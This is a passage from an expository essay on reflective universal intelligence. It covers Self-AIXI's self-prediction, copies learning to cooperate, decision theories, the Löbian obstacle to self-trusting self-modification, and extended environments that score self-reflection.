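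When the agent presses green, it also gets evidence about its own policy. The careful policy would press green with probability 1 and the careless one with probability ½, so the agent gives the careful policy more weight before the next game.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the careful policy | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Forecast chance of pressing green | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
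| Value of the left room | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Value of the right room | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Reward earned | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

From the second game on, Self-AIXI does what AIXI does, although it still expects less reward than it gets.

In longer tasks this process can repeat. At first the agent looks one step ahead and relies on a poor forecast of everything after that. Once the forecast accounts for this one-step lookahead, using it to choose the best action amounts to looking two steps ahead. Once the forecast accounts for two-step lookahead, the agent in effect looks three steps ahead, and so on.

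### The convergence theorem and its conditions

Catt and colleagues prove that, for every environment μ in the agent's class,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V^{*}_{\xi}(h)-V^{S}_{\xi}(h)\right]\to 0$$

as the history h grows. V* is the highest expected reward that any policy can have from that point on, judged by the mixture ξ. This is AIXI's own expected reward. V with the superscript S is the expected reward of Self-AIXI, and the average is over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in μ. With a further assumption about how well ξ predicts the results of AIXI's policy, the two agents' expected rewards in the real environment converge as well.

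The theorem requires two conditions that AIXI does not need. First, the policies Self-AIXI considers must include the one it actually follows, so that it has a grain of truth about itself. Second, its forecasts must be "sensible off-policy". The agent's shortfall is how much less it expects to earn than the best policy would. The condition limits how much larger the average shortfall can be after the worst possible choice of action than after the actions the agent normally takes. If each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as one a cycle earlier, the shortfall must be less than about 11% larger.

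A small change to the two rooms shows why the agent needs this condition. Suppose the left room has a single button, which gives a reward of 0.7. Self-AIXI still values the right room at 0.6, so it goes left and presses the only button, learning nothing about whether it is careful or careless. It does the same in every later game, and after 100 games it has collected 70, while AIXI has collected 100. Self-AIXI's forecast is 0.4 too low for the right room and correct for the left, and the condition excludes this kind of difference. Two visits to the right room would have corrected the forecast. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) states that Self-AIXI must also explore enough to gather correct data about its environment.

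Catt and colleagues did not prove that either condition holds for a broad class of policies, but they conjectured that forecasts would be sensible off-policy except in exotic cases. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Marcus Hutter and others, reports that this off-policy condition fails for Solomonoff mixtures. Its remedy is to let the agent look further ahead as time passes, which brings back some of the planning that self-prediction was meant to replace. The other condition, a grain of truth about oneself, is easier to meet. Both that paper and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* meet it with reflective oracles.

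If all the conditions hold, Self-AIXI can match AIXI's expected reward under ξ but never exceed it, because AIXI's is the highest possible by definition. The Legg–Hutter score is the same kind of average, so the self-model cannot raise an agent's score above AIXI's. The self-model replaces planning but adds no new ability on ordinary tasks.

A self-model can still help when computing power is limited. Catt and colleagues compared practical approximations of the two agents in five environments. The self-predicting agent did better in three and equally well in the other two. This suggests that self-prediction can provide the benefits of planning with less computation. The results are only weak evidence that self-prediction is a separate ability, since a planner with more computing power could presumably catch up.

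### One mixture for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI's self-model does not help it understand a twin. Its percepts change only the weights of environments, and its actions change only the weights of policies, so nothing it learns about itself affects its beliefs about other agents. Catt and colleagues consider this separation an advantage because people can examine the self-model on its own. Meulemans and colleagues call Self-AIXI "decoupled" because of the same separation, as it models itself but does not treat itself as part of the world.

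Their alternative uses a single mixture, ρ, of hypotheses they call universes. Each universe describes the agent and its environment together and predicts both actions and percepts. Every action and every percept changes the weights of the universes.

Suppose a robot knows that its factory makes a cautious design and a bold one, and that the robot beside it probably came from the same batch. It gives the four possible universes these weights.

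| | Other robot is cautious | Other robot is bold |
|---|---|---|
| This robot is cautious | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| This robot is bold | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that cautious designs always act cautiously and bold designs always act boldly. If the robot sees itself act boldly, it can rule out the top row, and the probability that the other robot is bold rises from 50% to 80%. With two separate mixtures, each split equally between cautious and bold, this probability would have stayed at 50%.

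Meulemans and colleagues measure the link between agent and environment by comparing a universe's weight with the weight it would have if the two were independent. In bits, this is

$$\log_2\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

where π is the agent's policy and ν is its environment. If both robots are bold, the result is log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68. The upper limit on the agent's total prediction error is lower by the same amount, at 1.32 bits instead of 2. If the robots differ, the limit rises to 3.32 bits. So a belief in similarity helps when it is true and hurts when it is false. Averaged over all the universes by the agent's own weights, the joint mixture never predicts worse than the separate ones.

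Similarity is common enough to make this worthwhile. Animals share genes, developers build several AI systems from the same base model, and unrelated agents may find the same solution to a problem. Solomonoff's method also gives similar agents a higher prior probability, because they take fewer bits to describe together. If one agent takes 1,000 bits, two unrelated agents of that size take about 2,000, while two copies take only slightly more than 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior always links the agent's policy to its environment to some degree.

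When two copies of an agent have to carry a table through a door, an agent with joint hypotheses could predict what it would do at the other end of the table and expect its twin to do the same. AIXI makes no such prediction, and Self-AIXI makes one but has no reason to apply it to its twin. In this example, a self-model improves the agent's predictions of others in a new situation, however it then uses those predictions.

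The improvement still does not require a different kind of agent. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a decoupled planner would behave the same way if it were given all the predictions of ρ as a single environment. The planner would be certain of that environment, but someone would have built it from a model of the agent, so the self-modelling would have happened beforehand.

### The reflective universal inductor

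The joint mixture also needs a grain of truth, meaning that its hypotheses should include the universe that contains the agent. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI does not meet this condition, because no ordinary program can compute what it will do. Reflective oracles can solve this problem. Meulemans and colleagues adapt them to do so and also offer an alternative, the reflective universal inductor.

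In this scheme, a universe is a program that writes out a history, including the agent's actions, one bit at a time. The program may query an oracle about whether, after a history h, the mixture ρ itself gives a probability greater than p that the next bit is b. The oracle follows the same rules for answering as a reflective oracle, so a program can again find any prediction of ρ to any desired precision by halving the range with each query.

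This lets a program describe an agent that consults ρ to make decisions, while ρ includes that program among its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable oracle exists for any prior that a program can approximate from below. They do not know whether each prior has only one such oracle.

When a program never finishes, a reflective oracle may assign the missing probability to either output, but the inductor leaves it out, as Solomonoff induction does. However, the inductor requires each program to fix a limit on its queries before making any for the next bit, so agents using the inductor can look only a limited number of steps ahead. They must also all start from the same prior, whereas agents that share a reflective oracle can have different priors.

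### How two copies learn to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues study their agents in an infinitely repeated game where everyone sees every move. If each agent has a grain of truth and gives every possible history some probability, their play comes ever closer to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, an agent that considers changing its strategy may expect similar agents to change theirs too.

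The main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player cares only about the present round, so neither has the usual reason to cooperate, which is to encourage cooperation later. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent initially assigns probability α to its opponent being an exact copy of itself. Otherwise, it assumes that the opponent's policy was drawn independently from the same pool as its own.

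Let m be the probability that a policy from the pool would have defected in every round so far against an opponent that also defected. If the players are copies, a single draw from the pool explains both records. If they are independent, it takes two such draws. After a run of mutual defection, the probability that the opponent is a copy is therefore

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m}$$

With these payoffs, cooperating is better once the probability of facing a copy exceeds 1/2. Suppose α is 10%, that 5% of the pool's weight belongs to policies that always defect in this situation, and that half of the remaining weight drops out in each round. The probability of facing a copy is 10% at the start, then 17%, 28%, 40% and, after four rounds, just over 50%. In the fifth round both agents cooperate. Each sees the other cooperate, which makes a copy still more likely, so they cooperate from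 then on.

If α is 4%, the probability never rises above about 45%, because policies that always defect fit the record too well. Both agents therefore defect forever. An agent with α above 1/2, perhaps because someone has told it about the copy, would cooperate in the first round.

Meulemans and colleagues then show that a decoupled agent can do equally well. They give weight α to the agent's hypothesis that the environment copies its move. The agent learns to cooperate under the same threshold as before, although the hypothesis is wrong about why the moves match. This is a worked version of the reply that AIXI could learn to cooperate with its twin by adopting a short copying program. Meulemans and colleagues think a high α is harder to justify for this ad hoc environment than for a world with two identical agents. In a bare game, though, the copying program is also very short. Their point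 is stronger in a rich world, where an agent may already know about machines of its own design and can apply that knowledge to a machine it has just met.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee that agents are right about moves they haven't tried, because only the moves they actually make can correct their beliefs. Suppose an agent has seen only mutual cooperation and gives a 1% chance to anything else. If it assigns that 1% to both agents defecting, it expects defecting to earn it 1. If it assigns the 1% to defecting alone, it expects defecting to earn it 3. Both beliefs fit what it has seen, but only the first supports cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in more general environments, where agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring, any set of deterministic policies is an equilibrium under some beliefs, because each agent may believe that any other behaviour would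 be disastrous.

### Whether a choice is evidence

The agents in this example follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the act an agent would be happiest to learn it had performed. An agent playing against its own copy would be glad to learn that it had cooperated, because the copy would then have cooperated too. Causal decision theory instead recommends the act with the best effects. The planning rule in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is deliberately evidential. It updates the weights of universes on the action being considered, while a causal version would update them only on percepts.

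A causal decision theorist can accept everything the agent believes about its copy and still object that the agent's action won't change the copy's move. With these payoffs, defecting gives the agent exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the copy does and however likely the two moves are to match.

Evidential reasoning seems to do better, since evidential twins cooperate and get 2 each, while causal twins defect and get 1 each. Defenders of causal decision theory, such as the philosopher David Lewis, reply that the evidential player is lucky to have a cooperative twin and would have earned even more by defecting against it. Defenders of evidential decision theory can answer that no copy ever has this opportunity, because a player who defects always has a twin who defects.

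Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the evidential rule. It makes new kinds of cooperation possible, and it suits current machine-learning models, which estimate what usually follows an action and do not easily represent interventions. Neither reason would persuade someone who thinks cooperating with the copy is a mistake. They also argue from Occam's razor that agents should expect similar agents to behave alike. But a causal decision theorist can accept this, since the dispute is about how an agent should act given that belief.

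Treating actions as evidence can also mislead an agent, as when the robot took its decision to run a task as a sign that its cooling worked. An agent with accurate hypotheses about itself could eventually avoid that mistake by learning that it runs the task whether or not the cooling works. Its actions would still be correlated with those of an exact copy, because that correlation does not depend on the agent being ignorant of its own policy.

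Yudkowsky and Nate Soares favour functional decision theory, in which an agent considers the consequences of its choice everywhere its decision procedure runs. The commenter who cited Fermat's Last Theorem proposed a similar approach. Such an agent would cooperate with its copy without treating its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. Meulemans and colleagues set the theory aside because it is hard to formalize in their setting.

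A reflective AIXI agent can know that its opponent is a copy and still defect. The framework of Meulemans and colleagues lets us test the opposite case by keeping the evidential rule and removing the link between the agent's own policy and its opponent's. In a single game where neither agent believes that its move causes the other's, both defect and get a payoff of 1. The evidential rule therefore produces cooperation only if the agent has a model that connects it to its copy.

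## Is trusting one's own future reasoning a further part of reflectivity?

Self-trust is an agent's justified reliance on the conclusions of its own later or modified reasoning. It differs from self-prediction. For example, a man who hands over his car keys before a party predicts that he will later feel fit to drive, but he does not trust that judgement. Self-trust matters most to a machine that rewrites itself, because the rewritten version will make all its later decisions. Löb's theorem (1955) prevents such a machine from proving that its own reasoning is always right, but the machine can still have good grounds for confidence in it. AIXI does not need such a proof or such confidence.

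### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program with two parts. One part acts in the world by any method, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs about the whole program, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function. When it finds a new program and a proof that switching to it brings higher expected utility than carrying on as before, it switches. The new program may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

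If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching for other rewrites. Suppose it has found a rewrite worth 80 points, but by searching further it could expect to find one worth 90, even after allowing for the delay. Then no correct proof can show that switching now is better. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that waiting for a better one would have had lower expected utility. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, because anything can be proved from inconsistent ones.

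The machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber accepts this limit and remarks that where no proof exists, people can't do much either.

### The 2004 exchange

Yudkowsky objected that before replacing its proof checker, the machine would have to prove that whatever the new checker accepts is true. Wei Dai, another member of the mailing list, answered that the purpose of a new checker is speed, so the machine only has to prove that the new checker accepts the same theorems as the old one.

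Yudkowsky replied that doing the same thing faster is not always better. If a machine keeps pressing a button that gives it an electric shock, doubling its speed doubles the shocks. To prove that a faster checker raises utility, the machine therefore needs the premise that the old checker leads to good decisions. He considered a separate test that would require a new checker to accept only what the old one would accept. But some parts of the machine would then have to stay fixed, and Schmidhuber had claimed that it could rewrite all of itself.

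Dai thought the right axioms would make this unnecessary. The designer could choose them so that the only way to prove a new checker useful was to prove that it accepted exactly the same proofs, but faster. Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this. He knew of no formal system for proving facts about expected utility, let alone about the expected utility of a theorem prover. Dai himself expected such a machine to miss many improvements and to be unable to fix a mistake in its axioms.

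Seven years later, commenters on the LessWrong post *AI reflection problem* still disagreed about whether Dai had solved the problem. Some thought he had, at least when the new checker was exactly equivalent to the old one. Another objected that the machine would be assuming its own consistency, and could not prove that a successor making the same assumption would act well.

### Löb's theorem

Write □P for "P has a proof in this system". The formula □P → P then means that if P has a proof, P is true. This seems harmless, since nobody would use a formal system without believing what it proves. But the logician Martin Löb showed that a system with enough arithmetic can prove this about P only if it can also prove P itself:

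$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P$$

The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then P", and suppose the system can prove □P → P.

1. If L has a proof, the system can check it, and so can also prove that L has a proof. These two results together give P, so P has a proof too. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if L has a proof, then P has a proof".
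2. From this and □P → P, it proves "if L has a proof, then P".
3. That sentence is L, so the system has now proved L.
4. It can check this proof, so it also proves that L has a proof. With step 2, this gives P.

A system that could prove □P → P for every sentence P could prove it for "0 = 1", and would then prove that 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

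Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving it safe, and wants to hand over to a successor with the same axioms and rule. It must first prove, for each action the successor might take, that the action is safe if the successor proves it safe. This is □P → P again, where P is "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe. It would have to do all the successor's safety proofs in advance, which defeats the purpose of handing over. A successor with stronger axioms is no easier to approve, because it proves everything the agent proves. Showing that the successor's safety proofs can be trusted would mean showing the same of the agent's own.

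Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. An agent can still check a particular proof line by line, but to approve a successor it must vouch for proofs that nobody has written yet. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent cannot even affirm the soundness of the reasoning it already uses.

The obstacle also affects theories of knowledge and belief that do not involve proofs. In a standard logic of knowledge, an agent knows that whatever it knows is true. If it can also form sentences like L, the same four steps lead it to "know" everything, including contradictions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds this problem in several logics used to model agents in game theory and computer science, and proposes two weaker logics that avoid it.

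### Successors with weaker axioms

A system can prove that a weaker one is sound. Call ordinary arithmetic T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁. An agent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ cannot approve another that uses T₀. Yudkowsky compared this loss of strength to that of telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that wear down as cells divide. A designer could start with T₁₀₀ to allow a hundred rewrites, but the machine's logic would get weaker with each one, even as the rest of it improved.

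*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduces a 2013 paper in which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff looked for a way to avoid this decline. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The paper gives two ways to construct an endless chain of agents in which each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that these technical methods only partly answer the underlying questions about rational coherence.

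Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, study a machine much like Schmidhuber's that exists inside its world. They show that, under certain assumptions about the outside world, the machine can justify minor changes that leave most of its architecture intact. These guarantees are as certain as their axioms, which the agent still has to take on trust.

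### Trust in degrees

An agent can also be very confident in its future conclusions without claiming that they will all be true. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) constructs a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it runs for longer. Before calculating the trillionth digit of π, it might assign a probability of 10% to the claim that the digit is 7. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, so a bet that pays 1 if this claim is true would cost 0.1. The program sets its prices so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

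This condition leads to a form of self-trust. If Pₙ(φ) is the probability that the program gives to statement φ on day n, and m is a later day, then roughly

$$P_n\big(\varphi\mid P_m(\varphi)>0.95\big)\gtrsim 0.95$$

The symbol ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows". Suppose the program now gives φ a probability of 20%, and assigns a 10% probability to later giving φ more than 95%. That possibility must then account for at least 9.5 of the 20 percentage points.

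A lower figure would let a trader profit. If the program sold a bet on φ for 0.6, with a refund unless the later price exceeded 0.95, a trader could buy the bet and either get the refund or sell it later for more than 0.95. Doing this with many statements would bring unlimited profits, which the program's prices rule out.

Self-reference creates one exception. Take the statement "on day m, I will give this statement a probability below 0.5". If the later probability is exactly 0.5, the statement is false. So if the program assumes that it will later give exactly 0.5, it now gives the statement a very low probability and does not defer to its future self. If it assumes only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it now gives about 0.5. The theorem allows for this by blurring the threshold slightly. The post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes an earlier theory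 that also let an agent know its own probabilities almost exactly, but its developers had not yet shown whether it overcame the Löbian obstacle.

Logical induction guarantees self-trust only in the long run, with no limit on how long the error may take to become small. The guarantee also applies only to a program that keeps reasoning by the same method, so it does not cover a successor with a different design. Even so, a participant in the LessWrong thread *seeking collaborators* had lost interest in the Löbian approach, because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and the probabilistic solutions looked much less suspicious.

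### Track records instead of proofs

Some critics think proof is the wrong standard. Michael Roy Ames, replying to Yudkowsky in 2004, argued that people avoid these paradoxes by accepting a reasonable level of doubt. He thought a machine should test its changes in the world even after proving they were improvements. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that any proof about the environment depends on assumed probabilities, including how reliable the agent's memory is. Since these assumptions are arbitrary, such a proof is no more reliable than a statistical calculation.

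Schmidhuber had already used a method based on track records, the success-story algorithm, in practical work. It undoes any self-modification that has not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. If a learner earns 2 points an hour at first, 3 after one change and 2.5 after another, the algorithm keeps the first change and undoes the second. Schmidhuber considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because the older method does not necessarily favour changes that are provably the best.

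Track records give little protection against changes that could fail catastrophically, because a machine can't undo a change that has destroyed it. If each change carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of ruin, a machine that makes 1,000 changes has only a 37% chance of surviving them all. Establishing with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than that would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) that no automatic check that always reaches a decision can accept all real improvements and nothing else. Suppose the present agent outputs 0 on a task where success means outputting 1. A proposed replacement runs the check on itself, then outputs 0 if the check accepts it and 1 if the check rejects it. The check therefore either accepts a replacement that does no better than the present agent or rejects one that does. This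 holds whether the check uses proofs or tests. A check that accepts only proven improvements can be safe, but it will miss some real ones.

If the agent limits the running time of each test and the number of proposals, it can test every proposal. But this finds improvements only in the limited test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers the true one. For example, each new version might solve one more of the tested problems and fail two more of the others. Its good track record would then lead the agent to trust itself more even as its true score fell.

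### Predicting oneself and trusting oneself

A person who is about to check a long sum trusts the answer she will get without knowing what it will be. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) distinguishes a logical inductor's similar trust in its future beliefs from its accurate beliefs about its current ones.

The two abilities still share a difficulty, because an agent that only reasons about its next action can also go wrong through Löb's theorem. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 would bring more money, and takes the $10 if it finds none. Let P be "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. Both halves of P would then be true, the first because the agent gets $5, and the second because logic counts an "if"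 statement as true when its condition is false. The agent can work this out, so it can prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P, and given enough time to search, it takes the $5.

Self-trust is also not purely a problem about the self, because the Löbian obstacle arises with any reasoner at least as strong as the agent, including a stranger. The agent needs to be able to judge reasoners, including its future self. This is some evidence against treating self-trust as a separate faculty of self-knowledge, although an agent can hardly refuse to rely on itself, as it could with a stranger.

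### Why AIXI has no successor to trust

AIXI's formula assumes that the same rule, with the same unlimited calculation, will choose every later action, so AIXI has no successor to approve and no use for a faster version of itself. Its lack of self-trust therefore does it no harm unless the environment can rewrite the agent, in which case the formula no longer describes what the agent will do. A copy of AIXI poses a different kind of problem, because the copy is part of AIXI's world and AIXI can lose reward by misrepresenting it.

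AIXItl has limited computing power, so it could benefit from a faster proof searcher, but its definition does not let it change the one it has. Before its first action, it searches through proofs up to length L, which takes on the order of L · 2^L steps, or about 10^32 if L is 100 bits. Schmidhuber imagines a Gödel machine that starts with AIXItl as its problem solver, in a world where the best plan is to keep pressing a lever. With a simple set of axioms about this world, the machine can quickly prove that it should interrupt AIXItl's proof search and start pressing the lever.

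The Gödel machine gets more reward here, but the example does not refute Hutter's claim for AIXItl, because that claim does not count computing time. The example is also poor evidence for the value of self-trust, since a program that only presses a lever does no further reasoning that the machine would have to trust. A better test would be a task where the best successor also improves itself by reasoning. One commenter on *AI reflection problem* found no convincing argument in Schmidhuber's writings that the search for a first rewrite would ever end in more complex cases.

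## Can self-reflection be scored as universal intelligence is?

The environments in the Legg–Hutter measure respond only to what an agent has actually done. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposed adding environments that respond to what the agent would do in other situations. An agent's self-reflection score would be its average reward over all of them. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, who wrote the paper, tried a rough version on several learning programs. But an agent can do well on such tests with hardly any self-model, and the ranking of agents depends on the choice of reference machine.

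### Environments that simulate the agent

In an ordinary obstacle course, spikes might appear when the player steps on a certain button. Alexander and colleagues imagine a course with no button, where spikes appear if the player would have stepped on one had it been there. A player who never considered what he would do in other situations would think the spikes were random.

An extended environment receives the agent itself as an input, along with the history:

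$$\mu(\pi,\;x_1y_1\ldots x_ny_n)=x_{n+1}$$

Here π is the agent's policy, each x is a percept and each y is an action. The environment can run a copy of π on any history, including one that never happened, and use the result to set the next reward. The real agent has no memory of the simulation. Replaying an ordinary game would not have the same effect, because the agent would remember the first attempt.

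Any existing learning program can play in an extended environment, since it still receives percepts and sends actions. The proposed score has the same form as Legg and Hutter's:

$$\Upsilon'(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E'}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The only change is that E′, the set of well-behaved extended environments, replaces E. An extended environment is well behaved if a program can compute it and an agent's total reward in it always stays within fixed limits. Without limits, one environment with a very large total reward could outweigh all the others. Most of the examples below give a reward of 1 or −1 on every turn forever, so they would need rescaling before the sum could include them, for instance by making each reward count half as much as the one before.

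E′ also includes ordinary environments, which ignore the extra input. The score therefore rises with ordinary ability as well as with self-reflection, and a brilliant planner with no self-knowledge might outscore a mediocre one with a lot. A more informative comparison is between two agents that behave identically in every ordinary environment, and so have the same Legg–Hutter score, but would behave differently in situations that never arise for them. Alexander and colleagues show that such agents can earn different rewards in extended environments.

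### The tempting button

In one of their environments, the agent goes from room to room, and a quarter of the rooms contain a button. In a room with a button, the agent gets a reward of 1 for pressing it and −1 for not pressing it. In an empty room, the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment simulates what the agent would have done if the room had contained a button, and gives a reward of −1 if the agent would have pressed it and 1 if not.

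| | Room with a button (25%) | Empty room (75%) | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Never presses | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If the agent presses with probability p, its average reward is

$$0.25\,(2p-1)+0.75\,(1-2p)=0.5-p.$$

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning programs here for 100,000 turns. A Q-learner keeps a table of the estimated value of each action after each observation, and DQN replaces the table with a neural network. A2C and PPO use neural networks to adjust the policy directly. Their average rewards, with the approximate share of turns on which the formula implies they pressed, were −0.45 (95%) for the Q-learner, −0.47 (97%) for DQN, −0.50 (nearly 100%) for A2C and −0.24 (74%) for PPO. Tossing a coin would have earned 0, so learning made all four do worse than acting at random.

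They failed because nothing they learn from connects the two types of room. Pressing a button gives an immediate reward, and in an empty room every action gets the same result. An agent that asked itself what it would do if the room had a button could notice that its rewards in empty rooms depend on the answer.

An agent that notices this could still do badly. When it faces a button, pressing it turns −1 into 1 and need not make any later room worse, so an agent that counts only the effects of its present action could understand the environment perfectly and keep pressing. To do well, it has to choose a single rule for all the rooms. Like the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, this environment therefore tests both an agent's self-model and its decision theory.

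The same is true of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a small, visible prize behind. Alexander and colleagues remark that when the problem is written as an extended environment, the best strategy is clearly to leave the small prize. This shows which policy earns the most. Causal decision theorists usually accept that result but still think taking both prizes is the rational choice.

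### A reward for ignoring rewards

Another environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent takes the action it would have taken had all its rewards so far been 0, and −1 otherwise. Suppose a simple learner can go left or right. It starts with left, then repeats its last action if the reward was 1 and switches otherwise.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | left | left | right | right | left | left |
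| Action if all rewards had been 0 | left | right | right | left | left | right |
| Reward | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

On turn 2 the learner repeats left because left has just earned 1. Without that reward it would have switched, so it loses a point. It continues to alternate between gaining and losing a point, averaging 0. An agent that always goes left earns 1 on every turn. An agent that worked out the rule would ignore its rewards in order to get them.

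Alexander and colleagues propose a modification called the reality check, which can be applied to any agent. The modified agent first compares the actions in its history with those it would have taken. If they all match, it acts as before. If any differ, it repeats its first action forever, rather like someone who decides he must be dreaming because he would never have done such a thing. A real history always passes the check, so the modified agent behaves exactly like the original in every ordinary environment, and only simulated copies ever get stuck repeating their first action.

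| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action with reality check | left | left | right | left | left | left |
| Action if all rewards had been 0 | left | right | left | left | left | left |
| Reward | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By turn 3 the simulated history shows the learner going left twice without a reward in between, which it would never do. The copy therefore keeps going left. From then on the environment rewards the learner whenever it goes left, and the learner discovers this by turn 4. Its average reward approaches 1, although it has learned nothing about what the environment simulates. It does better because its hypothetical behaviour no longer changes, which makes the environment easy to predict.

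One of the stranger environments in the collection shows the agent statements such as "If this observation were 0, you would take action 1" and rewards it for correctly judging whether they are true, which is close to testing its self-knowledge. Another rewards an agent for acting as if it had half its real learning rate, the setting that controls how much each new experience changes its estimates.

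A third environment rewards the agent for acting as it would if its whole history had happened in reverse. Alexander and colleagues wonder whether a person could manage this by playing someone who hallucinates that his own speech is running backwards. They accept that people may be unable to do it, since the measure is meant to extend beyond human levels. The environment is also too slow to run. Each new event goes at the beginning of the reversed history, so the environment has to train a copy of the agent from scratch every turn. Over 100,000 turns, that takes about five billion training steps.

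### What the experiments found

The 2021 battery contains 25 extended environments. Each also appears in an opposite version, with every reward multiplied by −1, so that agents cannot score by luck. For example, an agent that always goes left earns 1 per turn in the environment that rewards ignoring rewards and −1 per turn in its opposite, so its score across the pair is 0. Each agent played 100,000 turns in every environment, and Alexander and colleagues repeated the test with five sets of random numbers. They adapted the learning programs so that two copies with the same training would always act alike, because otherwise a simulation would not show what the real agent would do.

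| Agent | Score | Score with reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Simple | 0.757 | 0.715 |
| Q-learner | 0.540 | 0.572 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 |

The reality check raised the scores of all four standard learners. A2C gained least, about 0.02, which is still roughly three times the statistical error, and PPO gained 0.26. Since the check changes nothing in ordinary environments, the gains come entirely from how the agents would behave in hypothetical situations.

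But the highest score went to the agent called Simple, which has nothing like a self-model. It takes the first action that has never led to punishment after the current observation. Alexander and colleagues attribute its success to their unsophisticated environments, which they chose for theoretical interest. They also warn against reading the table as a ranking of learning methods, because they tested each with essentially one group of settings.

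In 2021 they conjectured that the reality check would help most agents designed for ordinary environments, on average over all extended environments. An environment could punish agents whose copies freeze, but they considered such environments contrived and expected a suitable weighting to give them little influence. In the 2022 journal version, they made a narrower conjecture about environments whose rewards depend on histories the agent could never have produced, and reported that experiments seemed to support it.

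These results are far from an estimate of Υ′, because the formula covers infinitely many environments and weights them by simplicity, while the battery weights 25 equally and omits the rest. The experiments show that such a test can run on a laptop and that agents with identical ordinary behaviour can get different scores.

### Players whom the guards pretend not to see

Extended environments might also be useful in computer games. *Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) describes a way to train computer-controlled characters to ignore a player they can see. When the player is pseudo-visible, perhaps after drinking a potion, the training environment simulates what the character would have done if it couldn't see the player. The character loses points if its real action is different.

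A character trained this way can still react when enough is at stake. Suppose a guard would lose 10 points if the player stole a treasure, and stopping him would take three turns, with a penalty of 1 point per turn. Stopping him is worthwhile if the risk of theft exceeds 30%. If the penalty were 4 points per turn, the guard would lose 12 points by stopping the player, so he would let the player take the treasure. Alexander and Pedersen also expect some loopholes. One soldier might accept the penalty and point at the player so that the others could fire. The others would not be penalised, because they would have fired at an empty patch of ground if their comrade had pointed at it.

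They suspect that current learning programs would struggle to discover what the penalty depends on. They propose annotating each observation of a pseudo-visible player with what the program would do if he were invisible. The program can then learn in the usual way that ignoring the note loses points. They prove that an agent with this addition behaves exactly like the original agent in an environment that supplies the notes itself.

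This proof bears on whether self-modelling is a separate ability, because self-modelling here amounts to one extra piece of information, which an ordinary learner can use without learning in a new way. Removing the note would also cleanly test whether the self-model caused any advantage. Alexander and Pedersen argue only informally that the note would help, and they report no experiments.

### Does a high score require a self-model?

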